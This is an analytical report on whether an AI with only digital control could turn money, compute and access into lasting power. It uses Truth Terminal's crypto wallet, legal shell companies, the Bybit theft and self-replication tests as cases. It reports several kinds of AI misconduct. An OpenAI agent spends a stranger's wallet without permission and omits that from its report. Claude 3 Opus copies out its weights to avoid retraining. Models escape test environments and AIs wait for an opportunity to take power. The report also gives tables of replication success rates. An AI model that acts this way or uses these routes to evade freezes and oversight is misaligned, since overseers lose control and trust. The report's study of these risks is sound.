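# Can digital control be turned into physical and political power without physical competence?

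## The question, and the steps between digital control and power

AI systems that are good with code and language can now operate websites, run programs and send messages, but few of them can do anything in the physical world. How much power such a system could gain is an open question in AI safety, the field that studies serious harm from AI and how to prevent it. If such a system obtained money, computing power or access to other people's machines, could it use them to gain lasting influence over what people do?

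The question matters most for misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in Joseph Carlsmith's claim that such a system would usually have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any aim. But an incentive to seek power is not evidence of an ability to get it, and this report is about the ability.

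Suppose a program holds a million dollars in cryptocurrency. This is plausible, since a fortune in memecoins, joke currencies whose price depends on attention, has already built up around a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Suppose also that the program needs a guarded building, a changed law or a working factory to achieve its aims. What must happen for it to get one?

The program needs a guard or a security firm for the building. Either the firm accepts coins or someone sells them for dollars. Someone has to sign the contract, and the firm will want a client it can sue. Then a person has to stand at the door all night, and the program has to check whether he did.

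The law is harder, because a million dollars can pay for advertising, research or a lobbyist, but a legislature still has to vote, officials have to apply the new law and courts have to uphold it. The factory needs premises, permits, suppliers, electricity and repairs for as long as it runs, along with staff who know things nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, imagines an extreme version of that last difficulty, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, replies that by then AI systems may have learned much of this knowledge on the job, or may be able to work it out by trial and error.

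### Terms

Digital control is the ability to direct money, accounts, computers or networks through software alone. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* offers a useful upper limit, a system without a body that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Digital control differs from intelligence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a careless owner can give a weak model broad credentials. Digital control also differs from permission, since a system's technical access may exceed what anyone authorized.

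Physical competence is the ability to act on the material world directly, by operating a body, a robot, a laboratory or a factory. The line between physical competence and digital control is blurry because software also steers robots. Zhu and Cai, reviewing the evidence up to August 2026, conclude that robots and automated laboratories can do bounded tasks but have not been shown to work reliably unattended in open surroundings. A program that pays a courier has no physical competence of its own and relies on the courier, who can refuse to carry the parcel.

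A conversion is an exchange of one kind of holding for another, such as coins for labor or labor for an organization. The idea comes from the study of international politics, where forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that rich, heavily armed states would get their way. Baldwin's 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* calls this the "paradox of unrealized power". Baldwin observes that the owner of an oil field has little trouble converting it into a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack has great trouble converting that ability into leadership of the Third World. Money is a medium of exchange between economic resources. Politics has no equivalent, although Baldwin ranks money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises among the political resources that work in the most situations.

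Baldwin compares two explanations for failed conversions. The first is that the holder had good cards but lacked the skill or will to play them well. The second, which Baldwin favors, is that the holder had a great bridge hand but was playing poker. A more intelligent AI would play its cards better, but if they belong to the wrong game, it must first obtain others, which its intelligence may or may not enable it to do. Some assets even become liabilities. Baldwin remarks that threatening New Haven's voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election there. A known link to a runaway AI's wallet could well do similar damage to a candidate.

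Durable leverage is influence over other people's actions that lasts even after they notice it and try to end it. If the program pays its guards through a bank, its influence over them lasts until the bank freezes the account. That influence is durable only if the guards would keep working without pay, or if the bank has a reason not to freeze the account.

A bottleneck is the conversion that limits the whole chain, so having more of the resources that come before it helps little. For example, a program that cannot tell whether its guards turn up gains little from a second million dollars, because the money would buy more shifts that it cannot check.

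### Effect, capacity and obedience

Arguments about AI and power often run together three achievements: causing one physical effect, keeping a capacity to cause effects, and having people obey.

A physical effect can be very large and still be a single event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that in a sufficiently vulnerable system one action could start failures that spread through existing dependencies after the AI has stopped acting. They add that anyone who claims such a cascade is possible must explain specifically how it begins, how it spreads and which barriers fail. A program that has stopped one pump may be unable to stop the next because the operators have disconnected that pump by then.

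Keeping a capacity means being able to act again next month, against people who have adapted. Even for software, this involves several separate things. Zhu and Cai distinguish the memory of a conversation, a task that can pause and resume, a stored skill, and a standing permission to act, and a system may have any of these without the others. They find much better evidence that AI agents can finish bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. A physical capacity also needs upkeep, since machines wear out and somebody has to pay for electricity.

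The limiting case is self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep their own hardware, power and supplies running without human cooperation. In January 2026, Cotra set out a strict version in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in which AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human dropped dead. To do so, they would have to mine quartz, make chips, and build and repair power stations. She also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and hold control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If so, they may not need to be self-sufficient to rule humans.

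Obedience is a relation between people and whoever or whatever directs them. Baldwin uses "power" broadly for any case in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do, and he insists that anyone who uses the word should specify, or at least imply, who influences whom and about what. A hired guard, for example, follows orders about the door during his shift but hasn't agreed to follow orders about how he votes.

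Capacity and obedience can each exist without the other. A power company could darken a city, but nobody takes orders from it. A judge can move almost nothing by her own strength, yet bailiffs, banks and prison officers act on her rulings. Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that neither resources like the company's, collective acceptance like the judge's, nor the ability to use force amounts to a stable capacity that works regardless of the social conditions around it. If he is right, we cannot determine how much power an AI system has from a list of its holdings, or from the fact that nobody has recognized its authority.

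### The five steps

The route from a digital holding to durable leverage has five steps.

1. Acquire a holding. A program may earn money, receive gifts, steal, or get a budget from its owner. The holding may also be rented computing power or a compromised system, which is a computer or network that someone can use without its owner's permission.
2. Keep custody, meaning practical control of the asset. For cryptocurrency this means holding the private key that authorizes spending. If a developer has a copy of the key, or runs the server on which the program stores it, the program's wealth lasts as long as the developer allows.
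3. Exchange the holding for goods or labor. The program has to find buyers for what it holds and sellers who will deal with it. Often it also needs a human proxy, a person who carries out physical or legal acts for someone who cannot do them, knowingly or not. Zhu and Cai describe one marketplace, RentAHuman, where a software agent can search for people, post a paid task, inspect the evidence of completion and release the money.
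4. Coordinate the labor. Ten people who each do one errand are not yet an organization. Somebody has to put the work in order, notice when it goes wrong and keep people from cheating. Economists call the last difficulty a principal-agent problem: a hirer who cannot fully observe the work struggles to get what he paid for. A hirer without eyes on the site has it badly.
5. Survive countermeasures. Banks freeze accounts, cloud companies close them, police make arrests, and workers quit when they learn whom they have been working for.

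Countermeasures can begin at any point. They come last here because completing the first four steps in secret or with everyone's consent shows only that an operation works while nobody opposes it.

This section lists the steps separately because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about catastrophes in general. For example, a wallet full of cryptocurrency is evidence that its holder can acquire assets, but very little evidence that the holder can run a factory.

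Even if a program had an 80 percent chance of getting through each step, given success at the steps before, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation covers a single attempt. If the program can try again, or thousands of copies can try at once, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is higher. But a failed attempt also warns the people on the other side, so later attempts may face worse odds.

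Some routes also skip steps. An intruder who gains control of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines, can cause a physical effect without buying anything or hiring anyone. A persuasive system might attract volunteers and need no money. A company might put an AI in charge of a department that already has staff, premises and a budget, which would give it the first four steps at once.

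These shortcuts tend to leave some other part of the work undone. The intruder achieves an effect, but to win a concession he still needs someone to believe his next threat and give in. Volunteers can lose interest. The company can take the department back if it still has people who know how to run it. Even so, delegation looks like the most serious of the three, because it supplies both capacity and some obedience, and because the people who could revoke it may see no reason to.

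### The dispute

Those who think digital control is enough argue that an AI that can pay, persuade or threaten people doesn't need a body, because most modern power is already exercised through computers and other people's labor. A president or a chief executive does almost none of the physical work of carrying out their orders. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist, said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that someone who can manipulate people "can invade a building in Washington without ever going there". Karnofsky argues similarly, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI.

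Those who think digital control is not enough reply that money and access are claims that work only as long as institutions and people honor them. The president's orders are carried out because soldiers and clerks recognize the office, and a program that sent the same orders would not have that authority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), distinguish capability from power and expect control to remain mainly with people and organizations.

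### Why the answer matters for timing

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and code, but no comparable data exists for physical skills such as feeling whether a bolt is loose. Digital skill may therefore arrive long before physical skill, though people disagree about how long the gap will be. Cotra thinks fully self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving.

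Much of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, progress in AI would also advance robotics, and the gap would be short. Lee points to hands, batteries and repair costs. He visited a maker of sidewalk delivery robots, found that the machines worked well, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a good deal, but the robots were still not everywhere, even though the hardware had needed no breakthrough as far as he could tell. Cotra's forecast also allows for radically new technology that bypasses humanoid robots, which Lee considers much less likely to come soon.

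If digital skill is enough for power, AI systems will be able to take power early in this gap, while robots are still clumsy and most people still regard AI as something on a screen. If it is not enough, AI systems may for a time try to gain power and visibly fail, and banks, governments and AI companies may learn from those failures.

AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that people noticed. The regional news outlet KQ2 reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that some of their models escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, and that Meta then disclosed a similar case. These intrusions bear on the first of the five steps, and they happened well before any AI system could run a factory.

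It would be unwise to count on a long run of failed attempts as warnings, because these would happen only if AI systems tried to take power too early. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the general usefulness of power best predicts an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems mostly to behave well until they have an opportunity. A decade without attempts could therefore mean either that AI systems could not take power or that they were waiting.

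There may also be a long middle stage, which Cotra and Lee both take seriously, in which an AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces and do the physical work it can't. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace human labor. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered across the world and each needs someone nearby. If he is right, an AI could reach this stage only with the compliance of as many people as live in a large country, and he doubts that people would put up with the arrangement.

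## Cryptocurrency: from Truth Terminal's wallet to purchasing power

Truth Terminal, which has a memecoin fortune, is the best-known case of wealth gathering around an AI system. It is an X account whose posts come from a language model that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, trained as an experiment. Headlines called it the first AI millionaire. Its history covers the first three of the five steps, from acquiring a holding to exchanging it for goods or labor. At each of these steps, people did much of what the headlines credited to the software.

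### The bot and the $50,000 grant

Before Truth Terminal, Ayrey ran a project called Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of the AI model Claude talked to each other in an endless loop. These experiments produced a mock religion centered on "goatse", an obscene image from the early web. Ayrey then took an open-source Llama model and trained it further on text that included conversations with Claude. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told Agnew that about 500 megabytes were enough for the model to absorb his way of thinking. The Truth Terminal account first posted on 17 June 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*.

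Reports disagree about how independently the bot operated. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* describes a system that could post without human intervention. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* describes Ayrey reviewing the posts and releasing a selection. According to the Daily Dot, Ayrey said that he had the log-ins but did not post, and that he had deleted only two posts. He described a more active role to Agnew, in which he picks among branches of the model's text, finds the parts that stand out and generates continuations from there. His practice may have changed over the months, but his own account in that interview makes him something like an editor who decides which drafts the public sees.

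In the summer of 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, followed the account and began joking with it. The two then haggled in public, with the bot posting requests for $10,000 to $15,000 to improve the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "a little bit of financial security", according to Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. In July Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, more than the bot had requested in total. The bot had posted a Bitcoin address with a stray word at the end, and Ayrey had to supply the correct one, according to *this ai just changed investing forever*, from the newsletter Moneycessity.

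It is unclear what the bot achieved here. It negotiated before Andreessen paid, but he already liked the account, and Helm, a journalist at The Information, describes the gift as an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project. On that reading, the payment was a small grant to an artist whose work amused Andreessen. The bot's output listed more computing power and a $5 million coin launch among its goals, which resembles the resource-seeking that Tarsney's analysis would predict. But the same list includes planting forests and writing fart jokes, so it is weak evidence of a settled aim.

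### An anonymous coin and a public wallet

In October 2024 an unknown person created a coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a coin on the Solana blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. The new coin had a total market value of about $4,000.

Squiffs reports that people who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into talking about it, and that it eventually endorsed the coin. The attention pushed the coin's market value to $19 million. The order of events suggests that the traders influenced the bot at least as much as it influenced them, although Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Ayrey complained at the time that every branch of the bot's probable output had turned into "coin shilling"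 and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions.

The wallet came about in much the same way. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analytics company Arkham, reports that another X user prompted the bot to create one and that human intermediaries helped set it up. According to the crypto news site Unchained, the account made the address public on 12 October, and strangers started sending coins. Three days later the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000 at the quoted price, plus some $20,000 in other coins. GOAT's total market value had by then passed $300 million, so the bot's share was about 0.2 percent. The bot's posts helped create this paper wealth, but nearly all of it belonged to other people. Andreessen denied owning any GOAT or having any connection with it.

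GOAT's total value exceeded $800 million in late October and $1 billion in November. By the end of 2025, the coin had lost more than 90% of its peak price.

Meanwhile, people kept sending the wallet tokens they had created. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* counted over 300 different tokens in it and compared it to a billboard, because anyone could promote a coin by sending some to a wallet that curious people would look through. One such coin was SCOOP. Fans had found an outline for a token of that name in the old Claude conversations, with half of it to go to its fictional founder. They created the token and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The gift was quoted at more than $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Around then, Unchained estimated that the wallet held roughly $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in everything else.

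At the end of October someone broke into Ayrey's X account and used it to promote a new coin. Blockchain trackers estimated the intruder's profit at about $600,000. The hack damaged confidence in the project because followers relied on Ayrey's account to know what was genuine. Anyone who could reach Truth Terminal's followers for an hour could take money from them without access to the bot's wallet, and the bot could not stop this or recover the account on its own.

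### Who held the key

People controlled the wallet from the beginning. Blockworks noted in October 2024 that the bot could not yet sign transactions, that is, approve payments with the wallet's key. In *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, Vasileva writes about AI agents in general that humans control their wallets and can sell whatever the wallets receive. Ayrey could therefore have sold the coins, kept them or given them away, regardless of what the bot posted.

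The bot did have some influence over Ayrey. He told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", and IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* records an October 2024 post in which he describes a "misaligned language model" persuading a human. He may have been half joking, but a system that cannot hold money may gain the use of it by charming someone who can. That influence lasts only while the person still enjoys the system. Ayrey chose not to switch the bot off, although he could have and knew exactly what it was.

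Ayrey also bore the legal consequences, since the coins were treated as his property and had no other legal owner. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. A person who receives a coin quoted at $7 million can owe tax on more than he could ever get by selling it. Baldwin's point that some assets turn into liabilities applies here to the human proxy, who carried a risk that the bot could not share.

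In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallet and the project's intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, he said the foundation could afford to hire a team, make grants and buy graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. He called it a short-term arrangement and said the eventual goal was an autonomous Truth Terminal. The foundation made the money far more useful because it could sign contracts and employ people. It also made the bot's access to the money depend on a council and a finance committee instead of one man.

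### A model that signed for itself

Truth Terminal could not sign transactions because of how Ayrey had set it up in 2024, but newer systems can. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family and was in internal training. Its task was to update a crypto trading prototype and put programs on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. Putting programs there requires a fee in test tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found. After failing to get free tokens, the model found a stranger's account whose key was effectively public and used it to pay the fee.

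Its recorded reasoning includes a question about whether this was ethical and a justification that the tokens were worthless and as good as abandoned, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. The model then reported the task complete and left out where the money had come from. This happened on 26 June. OpenAI discovered it 91 days later, on 25 September, The Block reports. The company had expanded its monitoring earlier that month, according to the Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

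The tokens had no market value, so the model gained nothing it could exchange. The key was also publicly available, and real money behind such a key is usually taken quickly, so the case is no evidence that a model could empty a guarded wallet. It does show that a model can find a key, sign with it and complete a payment while nobody is watching. It also shows that the model's owner may take three months to notice, and countermeasures can't start until then.

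### Why a coin's market value is not spendable money

The test tokens are an extreme case of a general problem. A wallet's reported value is the number of coins in it multiplied by the price in the last trade, even if that trade was tiny. This value doesn't measure liquidity, the amount one can sell without driving the price down.

Many memecoins trade on automated exchanges, where a program holds a pool of coins and dollars and trades with anyone. The pool usually holds another cryptocurrency instead of dollars, but the arithmetic is the same. A common design uses a constant-product rule. If the pool holds x coins and y dollars, every trade must leave x × y unchanged, ignoring fees. The current price of a coin is y/x dollars.

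Suppose someone sells d coins into the pool. It now contains x + d coins, so the dollars left in it must equal xy/(x + d). The seller receives the difference:

y − xy/(x + d) = yd/(x + d)

If a pool holds 10 million coins and $1 million, the price is 10 cents, and a wallet with 20 million coins appears to hold $2 million. Selling all 20 million yields $1 million × 20/30, or about $667,000 before fees, and lowers the price to 1.1 cents.

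| Coins sold | Quoted value | Proceeds before fees | Share of quoted value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $91,000 | 91% | 8.3 cents |
| 5 million | $500,000 | $333,000 | 67% | 4.4 cents |
| 20 million | $2 million | $667,000 | 33% | 1.1 cents |
| 100 million | $10 million | $909,000 | 9% | 0.08 cents |

The seller gets x/(x + d) of the quoted value, so that fraction depends on the size of the holding relative to the pool. However many coins the seller has, they can't extract more than the $1 million that other people have put in. Selling in small batches helps only if new buyers arrive between batches, because otherwise the formula gives the same total however the seller divides the sale.

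The rule also explains how paper fortunes appear so quickly. If a billion of these coins exist, their total market value at 10 cents each is $100 million. A single purchase of $100,000 raises the price to 12.1 cents and the total to $121 million, making holders $21 million richer on paper.

Truth Terminal's wallet received about half of all SCOOP. Even if all the remaining SCOOP had been in one pool, selling the gift would have brought in at most half its quoted value. Other holders had some of the remaining coins, so the pool was smaller and a sale would have brought in even less.

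A real seller can do better than this simplified formula suggests, because a popular coin trades in several places at once and new buyers may step in when the price drops. But the formula also assumes that nobody else reacts, so the seller can do worse if other holders sell too. They tend to do so when a famous holder starts selling a coin that is attractive only because that person holds it.

A seller can avoid the pool through a private sale, by finding someone with enough cash and agreeing on a price. Ayrey's side sold Fartcoin, another donated joke coin, this way. ChainCatcher reports that on 21 January 2025 they accepted an anonymous buyer's offer on the condition that the buyer would not resell in a way that moved the market. Amaral (2025) reported in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* that Fartcoin still fell 13 percent in a day when the news got out.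 Private sales pose a different obstacle for software, because somebody has to find the buyer, bargain and be believed, which a finance committee did in this case.

### Checking the $40 million

Press reports in 2025 valued Truth Terminal's wallet at around $40 million. Vasileva's article gives a similar figure, $43 million in late January 2025, and shows what the wallet held.

More than $25 million of the $43 million came from a single donation of 90,000 tokens called BORI, or nearly $280 each. Another $7.4 million was leftover Fartcoin. (The article gives the number of coins as 5.1 billion, but at the stated price of $1.45 it should be 5.1 million.) The rest was spread over some 500 memecoins. Vasileva writes that the project could not readily sell these tokens without essentially killing the ventures behind them. The $43 million was therefore a poor guide to what the foundation could pay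 for, even though it was calculated correctly from the number of coins and their prices.

The Fartcoin sale is a better guide. Vasileva says that 15 million coins were sold, and Amaral puts the deal at $25 million, which would be $1.67 a coin. A 13 percent fall from that price gives $1.45, the price Vasileva quotes for two days after the sale, so the $25 million looks like the quoted value of the coins just before the news broke. The actual payment was probably lower, because a buyer who agrees to limits on resale usually wants a discount. Some of the proceeds went into buying more GOAT.

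That still leaves perhaps tens of millions, or close to it, which is more than enough to hire a team and buy hardware. Truth Terminal's posts created the holdings' value, and a few people with legal standing, a reputation and a willing counterparty converted part of them into spendable money. These figures can't be assumed to hold in late 2026. GOAT's collapse shows how far a memecoin can fall in a year, and a treasury made mostly of smaller coins has probably fallen as far or further.

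A system seeking purchasing power would be foolish to hold memecoins for long. Andreessen's bitcoin was worth far less on paper than the later gifts, but anyone could have sold $50,000 of it in minutes without moving the price.

### Identity checks, freezing and tracing

Arkham sees the case as a sign that software can own money without passing the identity checks that keep it out of banks. This is right for holding and sending coins, since a key works for whoever or whatever has it. But in most large economies, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for bank money must establish who their customers are, and a program has no passport. A human can open the account on the program's behalf, but the exchange will then treat that person as the customer and follow their instructions, not the program's.

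A program can bypass both the exchange and the bank if the people it deals with accept coins directly, such as workers on a task marketplace or a political campaign that takes crypto donations. But this limits its choice of sellers, because most landlords, utilities and equipment makers still want ordinary money from a customer they can identify.

Stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each, largely avoid the price problem because they trade in such volume that selling even a large amount barely moves the price. But the issuer can freeze them. Tether and Circle, the two biggest issuers, can both block an address so that their stablecoins in it can't be moved, and the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires the issuers it covers to be technically able to do this when lawfully ordered to. After a freeze, the holder's key still produces valid signatures, but the holder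 can't use it to spend the frozen stablecoins.

Each type of cryptocurrency has different weaknesses. Bitcoin and ether have deep markets and no issuer that can freeze them, but their prices swing and an exchange can refuse coins with a suspicious history. Stablecoins keep their value, but the company that issues them can freeze them. Memecoins have no issuer that can freeze them and usually receive little scrutiny, but there may be nobody to buy them.

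Exchanges can see suspicious histories because most blockchains are public, which also let journalists count Truth Terminal's holdings week by week. Vasileva reports that when an unknown trader swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for GOAT shortly after the private sale, observers connected the swap to the project. Tracing lets the next recipient see where the money has been, but it does not stop the payment. The record does not expire, so coins stolen this year can still cause trouble for whoever accepts them in ten years.

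Tracing can deter the exchange employees, suppliers and hired proxies whose cooperation an AI system needs, because they can all go to prison. It is less of a deterrent to the system itself, which need not fear prison.

### Property without a legal person

Even if a program holds its own key and nobody has frozen its funds, it cannot legally own property or make a contract. In practice, this matters most when a deal goes wrong. If a supplier takes the coins and delivers nothing, the program cannot sue, so a person who knows he is dealing with unowned software will always be tempted to keep the money.

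Shawn Bayern, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An American limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person, and its members can write nearly any rules they like into its operating agreement. In Bayern's construction, someone forms a company, adopts an agreement that it must do whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member, leaving it with none. The company can still own things, sign contracts and go to court, and the program determines what it does without being a legal person itself.

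Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warns that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and other antisocial business, where being impossible to punish is the greatest advantage. LoPucki thinks governments could hardly prevent such companies. Company law in most countries would allow algorithmic control, authorities often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company that dislikes one jurisdiction's rules can move to another. States that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict.

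Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that American company law does not contain the gap Bayern describes. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and the disagreement is partly over whether an operating agreement can override this. A judge may not read the statute generously if the company exists only to give software a legal shell.

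Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Bayern's construction avoids that question because the legal person in it is the company, and few people doubt that companies are legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more relevant because it would also bar AI systems from owning property and serving as company officers.

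Even a valid shell company has to deal with banks, and American banks generally must identify a living individual who controls a company before they open its account. LoPucki would reply that the company can name a figurehead and that nobody is likely to find out, and he may be right. But a figurehead whom the bank recognizes as being in control can withdraw the money, so the program would depend on that person as Truth Terminal depended on Ayrey. Legal personality also helps the program's opponents, because a court can fine a company, seize its assets or dissolve it, whereas a wallet alone can't be served with a writ.

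### What North Korea had at Bybit

Truth Terminal had friendly lawyers and no significant enemies. The best example of a holder that everybody was trying to stop comes from the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week.

Bybit offered a bounty, and investigators followed the coins in public. The BBC reported in March that the thieves had put at least $300 million, about a fifth of what they stole, beyond recovery. In April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6 percent of the money was still traceable, 27.6 percent had "gone dark", and exchanges and issuers had frozen 3.8 percent. The roughly $400 million that investigators had lost track of after two months is the best available measure of the thieves' success. The thieves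 may not have cashed out all of that money, and they may have sold some of the coins that investigators could still trace.

Both sides of the dispute can use these figures. They count against the view that banks and exchanges would simply shut out a runaway AI, since the freezes caught less than 4 percent even with the whole industry on alert. A program that took one ten-thousandth of the total would have had $150,000 and attracted much less attention. The first $300 million disappeared within about three weeks, while OpenAI took thirteen weeks to notice that its own model had used a stranger's wallet.

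However, most of the money was still traceable two months later, and the thieves had help that no AI system has. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told the BBC that they seemed to pause for only a few hours a day, possibly because they worked in shifts. An AI system could easily match that staffing, probably at lower cost, but it could not match the other support North Korea gives its hackers. North Korea provides a territory where no foreign police force can reach them, and it has spent decades building ties with traders and middlemen abroad who will handle goods and money that others refuse. It also has an immediate use for the proceeds, because it already runs an army and a weapons program.

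Middlemen would have less reason to deal honestly with a program than with North Korea, whose agents might retaliate, because someone who cheats an anonymous wallet risks only losing a customer. The program could pay more for honesty, pay in installments, or compare the work of several middlemen, but each of these would add some expense. A patient human partner in a country that does not extradite would solve most of these problems, though the partner might keep the money.

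## Compute: what it buys, and who can switch it off

A program with money to spend can hire people or rent computers. Computing power, or compute, is the only holding that gives an AI system more copies of itself. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and any server with suitable processors can run a copy of that file. A second server therefore adds a second worker with the same skills, which needs no training or contract. Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on this, since he puts the number of possible copies in the hundreds of millions.

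A program can use compute to run copies of itself that do work on a screen, so it doesn't have to find and pay people for that work. The copies can write software, answer customers or look for more servers, but no number of them can do physical work such as carrying a parcel.

Compute is also the most physical of digital holdings. A private key fits on a slip of paper, but a server needs space in someone's building, a power contract, and technicians to replace failed parts. A server with two H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, draws roughly 2 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as an electric heater. The building's owner, the utility and the technicians can each shut the server off if they know which one it is.

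### Getting hold of a model

To run outside its developer's control, an AI system first needs a copy of a model's weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, so those don't have to be stolen. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, cites outside data that put these open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

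Closed models are harder to obtain. Customers send text to a model such as Claude or GPT, but the weights stay on the company's servers, so a copy would have to get past the company's security. Some models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them the chance. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. Because the researchers had arranged the opportunity, these figures measure how readily the model took it and are little evidence of how well AI companies protect their weights.

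A closed model that can't take its own weights could install a published model and give it instructions. The published model would be weaker and might misunderstand the instructions or refuse them. The closed model could also keep its notes and instructions on an ordinary computer and buy answers from an AI company like any other customer. That requires no special hardware, but the AI company can close the account.

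An agent could also stay inside the company and use its machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact information or withdraw silently from the exercise, so the evidence METR saw may have been somewhat favorable to them. An agent inside the company would not pay rent for its hardware, but the hardware's owner would have every reason to look for it.

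### Getting machines

METR's 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a danger in their own right, and found no decisive barrier to their large-scale replication. At the time, no model could complete every step of this process, so researchers began by measuring the steps separately.

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether AI models can replicate themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Five leading models tested in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Across AISI's self-replication tests, success rates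 rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, and AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that a loss of human control would require AI systems to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world, and that current systems could not do this.

Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a test of the whole sequence. They told an AI agent to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there, and they counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves, but the Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

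| Model | Attempts, without refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
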